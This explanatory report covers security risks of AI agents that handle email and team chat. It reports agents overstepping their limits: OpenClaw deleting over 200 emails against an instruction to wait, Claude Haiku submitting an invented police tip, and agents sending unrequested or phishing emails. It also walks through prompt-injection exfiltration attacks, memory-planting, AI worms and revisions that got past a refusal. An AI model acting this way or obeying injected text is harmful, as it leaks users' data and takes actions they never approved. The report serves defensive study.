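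Aim Labs called EchoLeak a "zero-click" vulnerability because the employee did not have to click on anything, but the employee did have to ask Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives staff onboarding, HR guides and leave of absence as examples, all subjects that employees in most firms eventually ask about.

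The attack could take only what was in the model's input at that moment, which is much less than a whole mailbox. But the attacker's email stayed in the mailbox, so the model could presumably read it again when the employee asked another question.

Ravia believes that no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The company published its notice on 11 June and rated the flaw critical. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

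Reddy and Gujral describe two changes Microsoft made to Copilot. It now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and the patches reportedly added options to keep it from using outside messages in certain contexts. The second change more directly addresses the cause, which was that a stranger's text and the firm's private documents entered the same input. But it also makes Copilot less useful to someone like the accounts manager, who often asks about what customers have written.

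Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, but they mean it worked against a product in use. A victim would have found the theft hard to notice, but the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service, so the company was probably better placed than anyone else to look for signs of misuse.

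Willison (2025), in a post also called *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen other products. His *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a similar flaw in an email program. When a user asked Superhuman's assistant to summarise recent mail, one hostile message made it send content from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. As with EchoLeak, the data left through an image address on an approved site, in this case one of Google's. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

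### ShadowLeak, SearchLeak and Manus

ShadowLeak, an attack that the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research. In this mode the agent spends up to half an hour searching the web and any connected accounts before writing a report. In the test described in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the researchers connected a Gmail account and turned on web browsing. The inbox held the attacker's email and an HR email containing an employee's name and address. When the user asked for research on that day's messages about a new employee, the agent read both emails and then sent the employee's details to the attacker's server by including them in a web address it opened.

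In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request that leaked the data, whereas in EchoLeak the victim's browser made it. Nothing appeared on the ShadowLeak victim's screen, and an employer monitoring its own computers and network would have had nothing to detect. OpenAI limited the sites from which ChatGPT could display images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

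Deep Research refused Radware's early attempts and treated the web address as suspicious. The researchers revised the email until the theft succeeded every time in repeated tests, though they don't say how many tests they ran. A criminal could refine an email in much the same way on their own account before sending it to a victim. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware expects the same method to work through other connectors, such as shared documents and calendar invitations, but it demonstrated the attack only with Gmail.

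*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack that required the victim to click a link. The link, which the attacker could send by email, Teams, Slack or WhatsApp, opened Microsoft's real Copilot search page and contained a request that Copilot carried out as if the user had typed it. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image, with the search result in the image's address. The browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing, before Copilot's safety step had processed it, and Microsoft's search engine Bing passed the data on.

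Marking outside emails as untrusted would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker's text reached the model as the user's own request. Link-checking tools were unlikely to block the attack's link because it led to Microsoft. In Varonis's example, the attack steals an email's subject line, where services often put sign-in codes. Copilot searches with the employee's full access, so Varonis says meeting details and company files are also at risk.

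Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak as critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim has to click. Microsoft has recorded no exploitation and says it has fully mitigated the flaw.

A flaw reported in October 2026 affected Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail. According to TechRadar, researchers at Salt Labs first sent it an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus identified the instruction as malicious and told the user. But the researchers concluded that the agent had already been trying to follow the instruction when a safety mechanism interrupted it. They then sent harmless code in a disguised form, and Manus decoded it and ran it on a server before issuing a warning.

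The late warning did no damage in the test because the code was harmless. If the code had copied private files to an outsider, the user would have learned of the theft only afterwards. An approval prompt, by contrast, would have appeared before the code ran. Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws, and says the method no longer works.

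Researchers demonstrated all four attacks in tests, and the published accounts identify no real victims:

| Flaw | What the user does | How data leaves | What the researchers showed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asks Copilot a question on a subject the email mentions | The user's browser requests an image | Theft of private text from the model's input | Fixed in May 2025; Microsoft reports no exploitation |
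| ShadowLeak | Asks ChatGPT to research recent email | OpenAI's servers open a web address | Theft of an employee's name and address from a test inbox | Fixed in early August 2025; Radware describes no victims |
| SearchLeak | Clicks a link to Microsoft's search page | The user's browser requests an image through Bing | Theft of an email's subject line | Fixed; Microsoft reports no exploitation |
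| Manus | Has the agent process an email | The test did not try to take data | Harmless code from an email ran on a server | Fixed; TechRadar describes no victims |

### Deceptive requests with nothing hidden

An attacker can also ask for the data directly. Someone might pose as a warehouse colleague and email the accounts manager's assistant to request Harlow's price list. The email contains no hidden text and no instructions addressed to an AI. Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and distinguishes it from prompt injection, though it accepts that the two overlap. A filter that looks for injected instructions may miss such an email because, apart from the false sender, it resembles requests that colleagues send every day.

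Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) tested how an agent handles such requests. The test connected Pinchy, an agent running on the open-source personal agent platform OpenClaw, to a Gmail inbox filled with invented but realistic material, including passwords, customer records and conversations with colleagues. Varonis tried two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each with two sets of instructions. According to *Susceptible to phishing attacks*, a news report on the test, one set was a general profile with default instructions, and the other was a strict profile that added explicit rules for detecting phishing and verifying identity.

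| Email sent to the agent | General profile | Strict profile |
|---|---|---|
| "Dan", supposedly a team lead, asks from an outside Gmail address for system passwords during an outage | Sent the passwords and access keys | Sent the passwords and access keys |
| A supposed colleague working from home asks for the latest customer list | Sent the list | Sent the list |
| A stranger offers a $100 gift card through a link | Opened the site and entered invented details before recognising the scam | Blocked it immediately |
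| A fake timesheet service asks for access to the Google account | Stopped before granting access | Stopped before granting access |

The agent recognised the technical signs of fraud fairly well. It inspected the fake timesheet service's request, visited the site behind it and refused to continue. Many employees would not have managed this, though opening a hostile page carries some risk. But the agent also sent a stranger the details of 247 business customers in reply to one casual message. In the "Dan" case, the strict profile included an instruction to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. In its reasoning afterwards, the agent acknowledged that it had broken this rule.

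GPT-5.4 was more reluctant than Gemini to give information to outside websites, but both models were similarly vulnerable to a believable impersonation of a colleague. Varonis does not report how many times it ran each scenario, so the table doesn't show how often an agent would fail. Varonis also sells security products. Still, the test imitated an office inbox fairly well, and the customer-list request is the sort of email that a busy person might answer without checking.

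In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested deceptive messages on a larger scale, using 120 attack cases set in five kinds of workplace, such as a finance department and a hospital's administration. They ran 2,520 trials on isolated computers that blocked any real outgoing action. In 40 of the cases, the attack came in an email that appeared to be from someone the user worked with. The rest used web pages or the instruction files that OpenClaw agents follow for particular jobs.

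The email attacks on OpenClaw succeeded in 45% of cases when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% when it ran on GPT-5.1. The rates for three other models fell in between. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action in full, but that action could be putting false or secret information in an unsent draft. Leading developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

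The program around the model also affected the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran on OpenClaw, 45% of the email attacks succeeded, compared with 62.5% on Nanobot, a smaller agent framework. A firm that chooses an agent because its model did well in a safety test may therefore see different results in its own setup.

Wei and colleagues also examined why the agent trusted these emails. They planted five fake secrets in each of eight cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and counted how many appeared in the agent's output. When the workspace listed colleagues by name, so that the agent could match the email's sender to a known person, all 40 secrets leaked. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the attacking text unchanged, 19 leaked. Eight cases with one model is a small sample, but the drop is large.

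An agent can reasonably check whether an email's sender matches a colleague, but a match is easy to fake because anyone can choose the name that appears on an email. In Varonis's test, "Dan" wrote from an outside address and the agent still treated him as the team lead. Checking the address as well would not stop an attacker who has broken into a colleague's real mailbox.

The supposed sender's seniority made less difference than one might expect. In one of Wei and colleagues' cases, the agent leaked data to someone posing as the treasurer but refused a request in the name of the more senior chief financial officer. They concluded that the agent was judging whether a person in that job would plausibly make that request. Human staff learn to be wary of urgent emails from the chief executive, but an agent may be at greater risk from a routine request in the name of an ordinary colleague.

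### How much the agent's instructions matter

The developer or employer writes standing instructions, often called a system prompt, that shape how an agent treats every email. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured how much these instructions affect an agent's ability to recognise phishing. The study gave 2,000 synthetic emails, half phishing and half legitimate, to 11 models under 10 system prompts, for a total of 220,000 evaluations. The phishing emails contained real malicious links from public lists. For each email, the model had to decide whether to proceed with the link or block it.

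GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when its prompt put security first, but 97% when the prompt stressed efficiency. An employer who asks an agent to be quick and helpful may not realise that this could weaken security.

A model can achieve a low miss rate by blocking nearly everything, so Litvak also counted the legitimate emails that the models blocked. One of the best results came from a prompt that told the model to check whether the sender's address and the link belonged to the same internet domain. It caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But the sender and link matched in 98.4% of the legitimate test emails, which made the rule look better than it would in an ordinary office, where people often link to shared documents and meeting tools on other companies' sites.

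Attackers can satisfy the domain-matching rule by registering one domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link. On a set of 73 such emails, prompts built around domain matching lost up to half their ability to catch phishing. Litvak examined the models' longer explanations for letting these emails through, and 98% reasoned in line with the rule they had been given, which relied on domains the attacker controlled.

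Some models that did well under general safety instructions detected up to 19 percentage points less phishing when Litvak told them to concentrate on particular signs. Only four of the 110 combinations of model and prompt looked suitable for use after Litvak penalised those that blocked too much genuine mail.

Litvak's models could only proceed or block, and they could not look anything up, so the percentages don't apply directly to an agent that answers mail. The results do help explain why Varonis's strict profile stopped the gift-card scam but not "Dan". A written rule can direct a model to a warning sign in the message, but it can't supply facts that the message doesn't contain, such as whether the real Dan is at his desk.

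### Attacks that wait in the agent's memory

The email attacks described so far all took effect in the same session in which the agent read the message. Many assistants now have a memory, which stores facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. An email can exploit this by causing the agent to save an instruction for later conversations. Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, but most were brief proofs of concept for flaws that the companies then patched.

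*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) systematically measured a delayed attack on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, it stores the attacker's instruction in its memory, and the user sees nothing unusual. Days or weeks later, in a separate conversation, the user asks for help with a tax return and mentions their income. The stored instruction then causes the assistant to email the user's message to the attacker.

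The delay helps the attacker because people often tell an assistant things that have never been in their mailbox, such as a diagnosis or the details of a divorce, which a theft limited to stored mail would miss. The model is also more likely to trust the instruction when it returns as a memory. Developers train models to be suspicious of text that a tool has just fetched, but the program inserts memories among the assistant's standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

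Das and colleagues tested four kinds of memory and five sensitive subjects: finance, health, law, tax and identity. A computer program improved each attack email over as many as 40 rounds, and the researchers then tried the best version on new examples. The table shows how often the theft succeeded after 100 harmless conversations had taken place in between:

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
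|---|---|---|---|
| A list of saved facts, always included in the input | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts that a second model extracts from each conversation | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| A searchable store of past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Past conversations kept in the input until space runs out | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The GPT-5 figures are probably too low because the researchers reused emails tuned for GPT-5-mini. Repeating the full search against GPT-5 would have cost too much. Seven in ten attacks still worked unchanged against the searchable store.

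With Gemini, the attack's success rate stayed high from the first conversation after the email to the hundredth, with no steady decline. But results varied when Das and colleagues repeated the 100-conversation test 20 times, putting the harmless conversations in a different order each time. Against the simplest memory, which keeps past conversations in the input, the attack succeeded completely in 14 runs and did much worse in the other six.

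These rates are for a well-prepared attacker who knows the assistant's standing instructions, tools and memory design, and can practise on a copy. The simulated assistant also sent email without asking the user, whereas an approval prompt would have given the user a chance to notice a message to a stranger. Defences that restrict what the assistant stores or sends cut the success rate to between 0 and 5% in most configurations, but each also prevented the assistant from doing some useful work.

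Deleting the attacker's email does not remove the instruction stored in the assistant's memory. If the assistant keeps its memories as a readable list, the user can find and delete the entry. Das and colleagues found that the searchable kinds of memory leave no trace that a user can inspect, so the user might not know there is anything to remove.

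## What changes when an agent can send email as its user

The assistant that Das and colleagues simulated could send email without asking its user. Until early 2026, the connectors in mainstream assistants mostly could not send email, so a person had to send each message and was the last check on its contents.

### What the user gains

Letting an agent send email saves little time on a single reply, since the accounts manager could open the draft to Harlow and click "Send" in a few seconds. It helps more when an exchange takes several rounds or has to happen at a particular time. For example, the agent could write to every customer whose invoice is ten days overdue, check a week later who has paid, and write again only to those who have not.

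Arranging a meeting is similar. According to Anthropic, Claude can find times when several people are free, create the event, manage the attendee list and respond to invitations. That is enough for colleagues whose calendars the user can see. But the agent usually can't see a customer's calendar, so somebody has to propose times, wait for an answer and perhaps propose others. An agent that can send email can handle the whole exchange, including a reply that arrives while the manager is on a plane.

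A reviewer tested ChatGPT's ability to send email in June 2026 for TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. ChatGPT wrote an email pitching a story idea, found background information and a source link, and showed a box with the choices "Allow" and "Deny". The reviewer opened the details, read the message and allowed it, and it arrived seconds later. ChatGPT could not attach a file, which rules out much office email. Google's Gemini responded to the same reviewer that it could not send messages at all.

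### From reading to sending in 2026

In March 2026, ChatGPT's Google and Microsoft apps gained write actions, which let them change things as well as read them. AI Central's *Chatbot No Longer* places the release between 3 and 10 March, but AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps* dates the announcement to 18 March. The latter adds that ChatGPT could previously only read and summarise content from these apps.

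The companies' own records give firmer dates for most of what followed. The table draws on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, and on Anthropic's *Release notes*. The date for Claude's Gmail feature comes from Anthropic's post on X, which traeai (2026) reproduced.

| Date in 2026 | Product | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| March | ChatGPT | Sends email through Outlook and edits files and calendars |
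| 8 April | ChatGPT for organisations | Sends plain-text email from, or on behalf of, a mailbox that several people share |
| 8 June | ChatGPT on the web | Sends a draft from within the chat, through Gmail or Outlook |
| 17 June | ChatGPT | Runs improved scheduled tasks, at most once an hour, which can check connected apps for changes |
| 7 July | Claude | Sends email through Microsoft 365, and runs scheduled tasks with none of the user's devices online |
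| 18 August | Claude | Replies to and sends email through Gmail |
| 29 September | ChatGPT | Offers "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, and starts tasks when something changes in a connected app |

The June feature reached users slightly earlier than the table suggests, because Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web* reproduces an announcement dated 5 June.

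Business customers usually had an extra step, because Claude's and ChatGPT's Microsoft 365 tools needed approval from administrators on both sides. Someone with a personal Gmail account makes both decisions alone, probably in under a minute.

The ability to send email and the ability to run unattended arrived as separate features only weeks apart, and they matter most in combination. An agent that sends mail only during a conversation works at roughly the pace of the person typing, but a scheduled task or a dot can write to people while its user is asleep, if the user has let it send without an approval prompt.

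ChatGPT's team tasks, which OpenAI also introduced for large organisations on 29 September, make it harder to say whose message an email is. Several colleagues can edit the instructions for one recurring task, but the task uses an account that an administrator or team owner has connected. If the task sends an email, the recipient will presumably see the name on that account, even if someone else changed the instructions.

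### What a sent message can do that a draft cannot

A bad draft irritates the manager for a moment, but once the agent has sent it, the message is in someone else's mailbox. Gmail's "Undo" button works only because Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending each message. Outlook can recall a message, but only from mailboxes in the sender's own organisation, so it cannot retrieve anything sent to Harlow. A correction may limit the damage if Harlow reads it before acting on the original.

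Harlow also has no reason to doubt the message. To stop forgery, a domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the mail service can add a digital signature for the recipient's service to check. The agent sends through the firm's own mail service, so its email comes from a listed server with a valid signature. These checks establish which domain a message came from, but not whether the manager wrote it, read it or knew about it.

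This makes a sending agent useful even to a criminal who doesn't want the firm's data. In a common type of invoice fraud, the criminal poses as a supplier and asks a customer to pay into a new bank account. To be convincing, the criminal usually has to break into the supplier's mailbox or register a domain that resembles the supplier's. If an injected instruction makes the manager's agent send the request, Harlow receives it from the manager's real address, perhaps as a reply in a thread that both sides have used for months. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in reported losses in 2024 from this kind of email fraud and its variants, carried out without agents.

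An agent can also repeat a mistake quickly. A clerk who misreads the credit policy might promise a wrong refund to three customers before a colleague notices, but an agent working through a customer list could promise it to everyone on the list in a few minutes. Mail providers limit how many messages an account can send, and Google allows roughly 500 a day for a personal account and 2,000 for a business one. These limits are meant to stop spam, and either would let an agent email every customer of a small firm in a morning.

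### Messages that spread from one inbox to the next

An agent that can both read and send email can spread an attack. A hostile email can instruct the agent to copy that same instruction into whatever it sends next, such as a reply to a customer or a message forwarded to a colleague. If the recipient also has an agent that reads and sends email, the process can repeat without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link.

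*Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, demonstrates that a hostile email can spread from one AI email assistant to another. The researchers named their program Morris II, after the 1988 internet worm, and tested it on an assistant they built themselves, using then-current models including Gemini Pro and GPT-4. In one version, the assistant stored incoming mail and searched it for relevant passages when writing replies, as Microsoft's Copilot does. When a search retrieved the hostile email, the model copied its instruction into a reply, along with personal details from other messages. The recipient's assistant then stored that reply. In another version, an instruction in an image caused the assistant to forward the email to more people.

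Morris II ran only in a laboratory, against an email assistant that the researchers had designed. Later in 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari reported a similar result in *Prompt Infection*. In groups of agents that pass messages to one another, an instruction copied itself from agent to agent even when the agents did not share all their communications. The experiment supports the general mechanism, though it did not involve separate people's mailboxes. None of the four email attacks described earlier, from EchoLeak to Manus, spread to a second victim.

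An email containing an instruction for agents to forward it would spread widely, like a disease, only if each affected inbox led to more than one new one on average. Suppose each affected agent writes to *n* people, a fraction *a* of them have an agent that reads mail and can send without approval, and the instruction works on a fraction *p* of those agents. Each affected inbox then leads to an average of *R* = *n* × *a* × *p* new ones. With 40 recipients, 5% of them using such agents and a success rate of 20%, *R* is 0.4 and the chain soon dies out. If the share using such agents rises to 25%, *R* becomes 2, and the number of newly affected inboxes doubles at each step until the message starts reaching people it has already reached.

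These inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The calculation still shows why a worm that was mostly theoretical in 2024 deserves more attention now. The products released during 2026 raise *a*, since few people previously had an agent that could send email. Approval prompts lower *a*. Success rates are harder to judge. Many of Wei and colleagues' email attacks succeeded, but they wrote each one for a particular workplace, and a spreading message has to work on strangers' agents with different models and instructions. But every copy after the first comes from the real account of someone the recipient knows, and agents in Wei and colleagues' experiment leaked more when they could match a sender to a known colleague.

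### Messages and deletions that nobody asked for

In the best-known accident with an email agent so far, OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails in February 2026 after Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected it to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. The OECD added the accident to its public list of AI incidents as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

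*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the failure to context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a job grows too long, the agent's program replaces the earlier part with a summary. In this case, the summary left out Yue's instruction to wait, so the agent carried on with the task without that restriction.

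The agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox, but that inbox never held enough mail to trigger compaction, so the trial could not have revealed the fault. Anyone who tries an agent on a quiet account first, which is otherwise sensible, could get the same false reassurance. Deleted mail often stays in a trash folder for a few weeks, so a user may be able to restore it. If the same lapse had affected an agent with a list of replies to send, the user could not have taken back the sent replies this way.

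Agents in the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, sent unwanted email to people outside the project. In the experiment, several models pursue a shared goal, each with its own computer and email account. In late 2025 the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work, and Pike was furious. Simon Willison worked out from the project's public logs that the agent had found Pike's address in the record of a code contribution. Sage then told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

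Earlier that autumn, Sage had reported that its agents sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors or made-up information. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so few of the emails reached anyone. An agent connected to a real person's address book would have had real addresses to send them to.

A false police tip is a clear example of how sending a piece of text changes its meaning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the company's recent incidents into four kinds, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide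 in Philadelphia. The model filled in the tip form, writing that the sender recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a named street, although the page described no suspect. It then submitted the form to the real police website.

The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, among other things, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, and the text would have been harmless in a draft, but the model's intent would have made no difference to a detective reading the submitted form.

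The model submitted the tip on 18 July, but the police system flagged it as spam and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police department called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic describes the real-world effects of all these incidents as minimal. In the case of the tip, that was because of the spam filter, since Anthropic could not have withdrawn the tip before discovering it more than two months later.

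The same model made a more ordinary error in another evaluation, where it was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An agent using email can make a similar mistake, since some buttons and tools open a message for review while others send it immediately.

Other tests have produced messages that went beyond what anyone requested:

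- Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 included cases in which the model sent emails without human permission, as NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported.
- In a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic agent invented online identities and sent phishing emails to real software developers, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. Nobody had told it to do so, although its assigned task was already an attack.
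- Claudius, an agent that Anthropic set up to run a vending business, wrote emails reporting a supposed financial crime to the FBI and refused to continue trading. CBS News noted that the emails were never actually sent.

These examples all come from tests by developers and researchers, which often push a model harder than office use would. The tests cannot show how often an agent connected to an ordinary mailbox sends something its user did not want. Such errors may also go unreported, because firms have little reason to publicize them.

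### Who answers for an agent's promises

Courts and legislators have been fairly consistent that a business that uses software to deal with the public cannot disown what the software tells people. Other parts of the question of who is accountable for an agent's costly mistakes are unsettled, and Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, calls it an open question in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*.

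The case lawyers cite most often is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to travel after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow applications after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt brought a claim.

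Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

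The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer reasonably relied on a false statement and lost money as a result. It did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a contract. But the reasoning carries over easily to email. Harlow would have even more reason to rely on a promise of credit than a website visitor has to rely on what is plainly a chatbot, because the promise would come in a message from the accounts manager, in an existing thread.

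Contract law already allowed for software that makes agreements. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed them. In 2024 the United Nations' trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out.

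The model law also offers an optional rule that the other party cannot rely on an action the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that. Suppose the agent meant to offer Harlow a £40 credit and wrote £40,000. Harlow could hardly claim to have taken that seriously. A mistaken offer of £60 would look normal, and the firm would probably have to honour it or argue about it, so small, believable errors are the most likely to cost the firm money.

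Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that the harm had a different cause. The law doesn't settle how a firm and its AI supplier should divide a loss, which depends largely on their contract. In their standard terms, suppliers commonly cap what they will pay and tell customers to check the output.

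Criminal law fits less well, because many offences depend on what someone knew. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to give police information about an offence when one knows one has none, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* pointed out that the statute refers to "a person". The model in the Philadelphia case is not a person, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model submitted it. A user who deliberately told an agent to file a false report would have no such excuse.

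### Whether recipients must know that an AI wrote to them

No general rule requires people to label email that an AI helped to write, and a manager who reads and approves a draft is in much the same position as one who signs a letter written by a human assistant. The harder case is an agent that sends replies nobody has read.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering it. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that handles correspondence by itself seems to fit that description. But the Act does not mention email assistants, and the duty falls on the provider, who may not know whether a customer reviews each message. A separate duty to label AI-written text applies to text published to inform the public on matters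 of public interest, so it does not cover a reply to Harlow.

American state laws are narrower. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an automated account where none, or almost none, of the activity is a person's work. An accounts manager's mailbox probably falls outside that definition if the manager writes some of the messages and an agent writes the rest. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a customer clearly asks, and imposes stricter duties on some licensed professions. An agent that answers Utah consumers therefore needs instructions for what to do when a customer asks whether they are writing to a human.

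Disclosing that an AI agent wrote a message changes how much weight the recipient gives to its claims. The Philadelphia police objected specifically that an AI system had presented invented information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a killing. A customer who knows that an agent wrote an offer can ask for confirmation before relying on it, which may prevent a dispute. A firm can disclose this by adding a line to messages that nobody has reviewed, or by having the agent write from its own address. Disclosure does not make every message acceptable, however. The email to Rob Pike stated that it came from an AI system, and this did not soften his reaction.

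## Agents in team chat and personal messages

When the accounts manager's assistant handles email, it works for one person, and everyone who writes in is clearly someone else. In a chat channel the distinction is less clear, because thirty colleagues may write there and three may ask the agent for different things within a minute. The agent then has to work out who is allowed to give it instructions.

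Chat messages are short and rely on what everyone already knows. "Send Harlow the new prices" is clear to people who followed the morning's discussion, but an agent has to guess which prices the writer means and whether that person has authority over them. Members tend to trust what they read in a channel because somebody had to let each writer in. But Slack lets companies invite guests, such as contractors, and share a channel with another firm, so some members may barely know each other.

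### Automatic link previews

When someone posts a link, the chat services Slack and Discord fetch the page without waiting for anyone to click, and show its title and a picture under the message. Willison (2024) explained in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* how this can leak data. An injected instruction gets a chatbot to post a link with private data in its address, and the preview request carries the data to the attacker's server, as the image request did in EchoLeak.

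Johann Rehberger, the security researcher whose finding Willison passed on, noted that a program posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. A developer who forgets this may rely on restrictions that don't work. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* (2025) examined a Slack connector that Anthropic had published but no longer maintains. A developer could restrict the agent to posting in one private channel and conclude that it needed no supervision, since only that channel's members would see its messages. But Slack's servers still sent the preview request to an outside server, so blocking the agent's own internet access wouldn't have helped.

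### The Slack AI leak of 2024

Slack AI answers a user's questions by searching the messages that the user can see. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor described an attack on it in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker, who has an account in the workspace, posts an instruction in a public channel. The victim need not belong to that channel, because Slack's search covers public channels that a user has not joined.
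2. The victim, who has an access key stored in a private channel, asks Slack AI for it.
3. Slack AI retrieves both the private message and the attacker's post. The model follows the attacker's instruction and puts a link in its answer, with the key in the link's address.
4. The victim clicks the link, and the attacker's server receives the key.

The attacker never gained access to the private channel. Slack promises that its AI features use only data that the member asking can already see, but that restriction gives no protection here because the victim could see both the secret and the attacker's post. The victim's own browser then sent the secret out of Slack.

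Willison (2024) pointed out in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that this attack needed a click. That made it weaker than EchoLeak, as did the need for an account in the same workspace. The account requirement was already becoming less of a barrier, though. Slack AI took in only messages until 14 August 2024, when it began to read uploaded documents too, so an outsider could in principle hide an instruction in a file and wait for an employee to upload it.

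Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor's post, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. Slack now lists among its safeguards steps to reduce the risk of prompt injection and a web address filter meant to stop phishing. The filter addresses the 2024 attack most directly, but Slack does not say which of these safeguards came from the patch.

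### Claude Tag and shared connectors

Slack AI worked with the access of whoever asked the question. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in beta on 23 June 2026, gives everyone in a channel the same access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single Claude in each channel that works with everyone there. When a member types @Claude and a request, Claude works on it and replies in the thread. It may also answer a message that does not mention it, if it judges a reply useful.

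In a one-to-one direct message, Claude uses the connectors and account of the person writing. In a channel, it normally uses accounts that an administrator has set up for it. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons for using these accounts in channels. Agents now keep working after the person who asked has logged off, and when three engineers and a product manager are fixing a fault together in a channel, no single person's permissions are obviously the right ones.

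The administrator attaches a set of connectors to a channel, to a whole workspace or to all of the company's Slack. Anthropic says that what Claude can do in the channel then "never changes based on who asked". Suppose that, in the channel where staff discuss deliveries, the workshop equipment firm gives Claude access to its finance folder. A warehouse worker who can't open that folder in Google Drive can ask Claude what discount Harlow gets, and Claude can look it up and answer.

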